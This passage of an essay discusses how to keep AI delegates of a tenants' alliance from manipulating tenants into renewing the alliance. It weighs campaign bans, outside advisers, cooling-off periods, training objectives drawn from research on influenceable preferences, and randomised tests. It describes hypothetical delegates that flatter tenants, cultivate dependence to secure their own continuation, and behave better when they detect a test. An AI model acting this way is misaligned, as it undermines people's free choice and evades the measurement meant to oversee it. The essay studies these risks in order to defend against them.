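But an independent body controls only the ballot, not the conversations in the eleven months before it. It would probably have to take its facts from the alliance's own records. It could also lose its independence if the alliance chose it and paid its fees, since it would want to be hired again the next year.

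A ban on campaigning would address the conversations directly. For example, delegates could answer questions about rent during the last two months of the term but could not recommend renewal. Such a ban would be easy to evade, because a delegate that mentions a rent cut it has just won is both doing its job and advertising itself. The alliance could also campaign harder just before the ban began.

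The ban could also make the vote less fair. Landlords could still tell tenants that the alliance was useless, and the alliance couldn't respond. Satisfied tenants who heard nothing from it might forget to vote, which would lower the renewal rate of good alliances as well as bad ones.

A narrower rule might work better. The alliance could argue for renewal only in messages sent to every member in the same words, and the independent body would keep a public copy of each. A rival or a journalist could then check the claims. Private appeals would break the rule, but detecting them would require access to tenants' conversations, which many tenants would reasonably refuse.

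### Outside advice

A tenant could ask an agent outside the alliance to compare her rent with that of similar flats, read the alliance's report and tell her what the report left out. The agent might also flag manipulative tactics in a delegate's messages. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* shows users an AI system's manipulative tactics during a conversation, and its designers use shifts in people's beliefs to judge whether such disclosure helps.

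The House of Lords recognised that advice normally makes a person understand what she is about to sign, but that she may understand perfectly and still act under someone else's influence. Advice therefore doesn't by itself prove that she chose freely. A tenant who is attached to her delegate might listen to the outside agent, agree with every figure and renew anyway. That could be a sensible choice or a sign of dependence, and the agent would have trouble telling which.

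The adviser may also be less independent than it looks. If it runs on the same underlying model as the delegate, it may share the delegate's blind spots. If a competing alliance provides it free of charge, the adviser has a reason to recommend leaving.

### Delay and time apart

A cooling-off period gives people time to change their minds. European consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase. A tenant who renewed after an emotional conversation could cancel when she felt calmer.

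A two-week cooling-off period is probably too short, since more than a third of the effect of a persuasive political conversation with an AI can remain after a month. It also relies on the tenant to act, so the alliance would continue if she did nothing. The rules could instead require her to confirm her renewal a month later. But if 90% of willing tenants answer each request, only 81% will answer both, so more of them will lose an alliance they wanted.

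A trial separation goes further. For two or three months, the alliance would stop acting for a tenant, and her own delegate would negotiate for her alone, without any contact with the others. She would then decide whether to renew her consent. Pettigrew's argument about attention supports this, because the tenant would have experienced life outside the alliance and not just heard about it from the alliance's agents.

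If her lease doesn't come up for renewal during the separation, she will learn little about what the alliance does for her rent. If it does, she may get a worse lease for a year. She would also be alone while her neighbours still had an alliance, so her experience wouldn't show what a city with no alliance is like. Landlords might offer her a generous deal to tempt the others to leave.

If she is attached to the delegate itself, separating her from the alliance wouldn't test that attachment, because the same delegate would still be talking to her. Taking the delegate away too would test the attachment, but at first she might miss the delegate so badly that she rushed to renew.

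### Can training remove the motive?

All these safeguards try to contain a delegate that already has a reason to seek renewal. It would be better to give it no such reason. Leaving renewals out of the reward, the score that training increases, is not enough. A tenant's satisfaction ratings in November predict her vote in December, so training on the ratings could still teach the delegate to seek renewal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a related danger, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want towards its own ends and then appears to serve their wishes.

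*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses why this happens. Standard training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model in which preferences can change, including through the AI's actions.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After three of them, the total is

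−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him despite his initial objection, and he will be sincerely satisfied afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose instead. The table applies them to a tenant's delegate.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The tenant's at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
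| Final reward | The tenant's at the end | Anything that wins her over by December pays |
| Initial reward | The tenant's at the start | It can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Hers as it would have developed without the delegate | It gives up on helping her reach better views than she would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the delegate may not alter how her views develop | There may be almost nothing useful it can do |
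| Myopic reward | Her response to the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every outlook she might come to have must prefer the result to having no delegate | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. What a person would have wanted without the system is a natural baseline, but using it also rules out welcome influence, such as when a delegate teaches a tenant her legal rights.

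A December renewal vote most resembles the final reward objective, because the tenant judges the whole year by what she wants at the end of it. Carroll and colleagues think this objective gives AI systems a clear incentive to influence people. If they are right, a sunset clause would strengthen the incentive that makes renewals unreliable, at least when developers train delegates on the results. Keeping to the wishes she had in January would avoid that, but it would ignore changes in her life, such as a new job or a new baby.

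### Taking influence out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't try to decide which preferences are right. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to harm it by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, and a tenant's attitude to her alliance could be another. Their method then changes how training scores an action:

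ordinary score = value of the action, given the attitudes it would produce

path-specific score = value of the action, given the attitudes a default action would have produced

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. Under the path-specific score, training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

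Suppose a delegate earns one point for each dollar of rent it saves a tenant and 500 points if she renews, which she has a 70% chance of doing. It can spend a week either saving her $60 or sending her flattering messages that raise the chance to 90%.

| How the delegate spends the week | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Saves $60 in rent | 60 + 0.7 × 500 = 410 | 60 + 0.7 × 500 = 410 |
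| Sends flattering messages | 0.9 × 500 = 450 | 0.7 × 500 = 350 |

Flattering the tenant earns the delegate more points than adjusting the rent under the ordinary score, but fewer under the path-specific score. The renewal is still worth 500 points, but the delegate can no longer gain by changing the tenant's attitude.

However, a delegate with no reason to influence its tenant may still influence her by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommendation systems, with users who became more interested in whatever they saw. The method reduced the drift in users' preferences without noticeably hurting accuracy, but didn't eliminate it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes people safe only if side effects are unlikely to harm them. A tenant who talks to a patient, agreeable delegate every day could grow attached to it even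 if its training didn't reward that.

The method also requires estimating what the tenant's attitude would have been under the default action, and experiments alone can't show this over more than one step. The operator would need a good simulation of her, and the operator has an interest in its result. The method doesn't constrain the operator either, which could still launch whichever version of the delegate had the highest renewal rate.

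Later work accepts some influence and tries to limit it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares a person's expected preferences under an AI system with those under a baseline policy, and caps the total shift over a period and the shift in any single step. For instance, a delegate might be limited to moving a tenant's support for the alliance by 2 points out of 100 in a month and 10 in a year. This would make it harder to cultivate support slowly and steadily. But the cap applies equally to shifts caused by a true and important fact and those caused by a guilt trip, and someone has to choose the baseline.

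*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to understand why a preference changed before deciding whether an AI system should follow it. Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion about consent. A cap on how much a preference can change doesn't show why it changed.

Developers can also tell a model how to behave. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance that the person would endorse on reflection is acceptable. Enoch similarly thinks that people can repair a tainted preference by learning where it came from and endorsing it anyway, but he adds that the motives behind the endorsement probably must also be untainted. A tenant who reflects on her reliance by discussing it with her delegate may not meet that condition.

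### A randomised test

Outsiders would find it hard to inspect the operator's intentions and the delegate's training, but they could measure the effect on tenants. Suppose an independent body randomly splits the 1,000 tenants into two groups of 500 before the December vote. The first group hears from the alliance as usual. The second gets neutral information from the independent body, and their delegates don't discuss renewal. In the first group 92% renew, and in the second 71% do.

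The difference is 21 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 500) ≈ 0.046

or about 5 points, so the true effect is probably between 16 and 26. Because chance decided who was in which group, differences between the tenants themselves are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The alliance's messages produced about 105 more renewals than neutral information would have.

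This measures influence, but not what kind. The percentages would be the same whether 105 tenants renewed because they heard that the alliance had stopped an eviction, which the neutral leaflet left out, or because the alliance frightened them with a false forecast.

A third group would help. The independent body could check the alliance's factual claims and send this group the true ones in plain language, without the delegate's appeals. With about 333 tenants in each group, the results might look like this.

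| What the tenants receive | Hypothetical renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral information | 71% |
| Neutral information and the alliance's verified facts | 85% |
| The alliance's usual messages | 92% |

The verified facts would then account for about 14 points, give or take 6, and everything else in the messages for about 7, give or take 5. This division is still imperfect. The alliance chose which facts to mention, so some of the 14 points may come from a misleading selection, and some of the 7 may come from something harmless, such as a friendly reminder to vote.

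The test also misses influence from earlier in the year. If every delegate has spent eleven months cultivating its tenant, the neutral group has been influenced too. Some of its 71% may be manufactured, so a small gap in December wouldn't show that the consent was real. To measure the whole year's influence, some tenants would need delegates that stayed neutral about the alliance from January. Neighbours who discussed the alliance with each other would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. A delegate that recognised the test might also behave better until it was over.

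The test also cannot show which tenants' renewals were manufactured. If the messages discouraged nobody from renewing, about 355 of the 460 tenants who renewed in the first group would have done so anyway. Cancelling all 460 renewals to correct the other 105 or so would override the decisions of those 355 tenants.

The approach in *Etridge* suggests a better use for the result. A gap of 21 points calls for an explanation, and the alliance could be required to show which true facts had persuaded the extra tenants. If it couldn't, the independent body could give the first group the neutral information and ask them to vote again.
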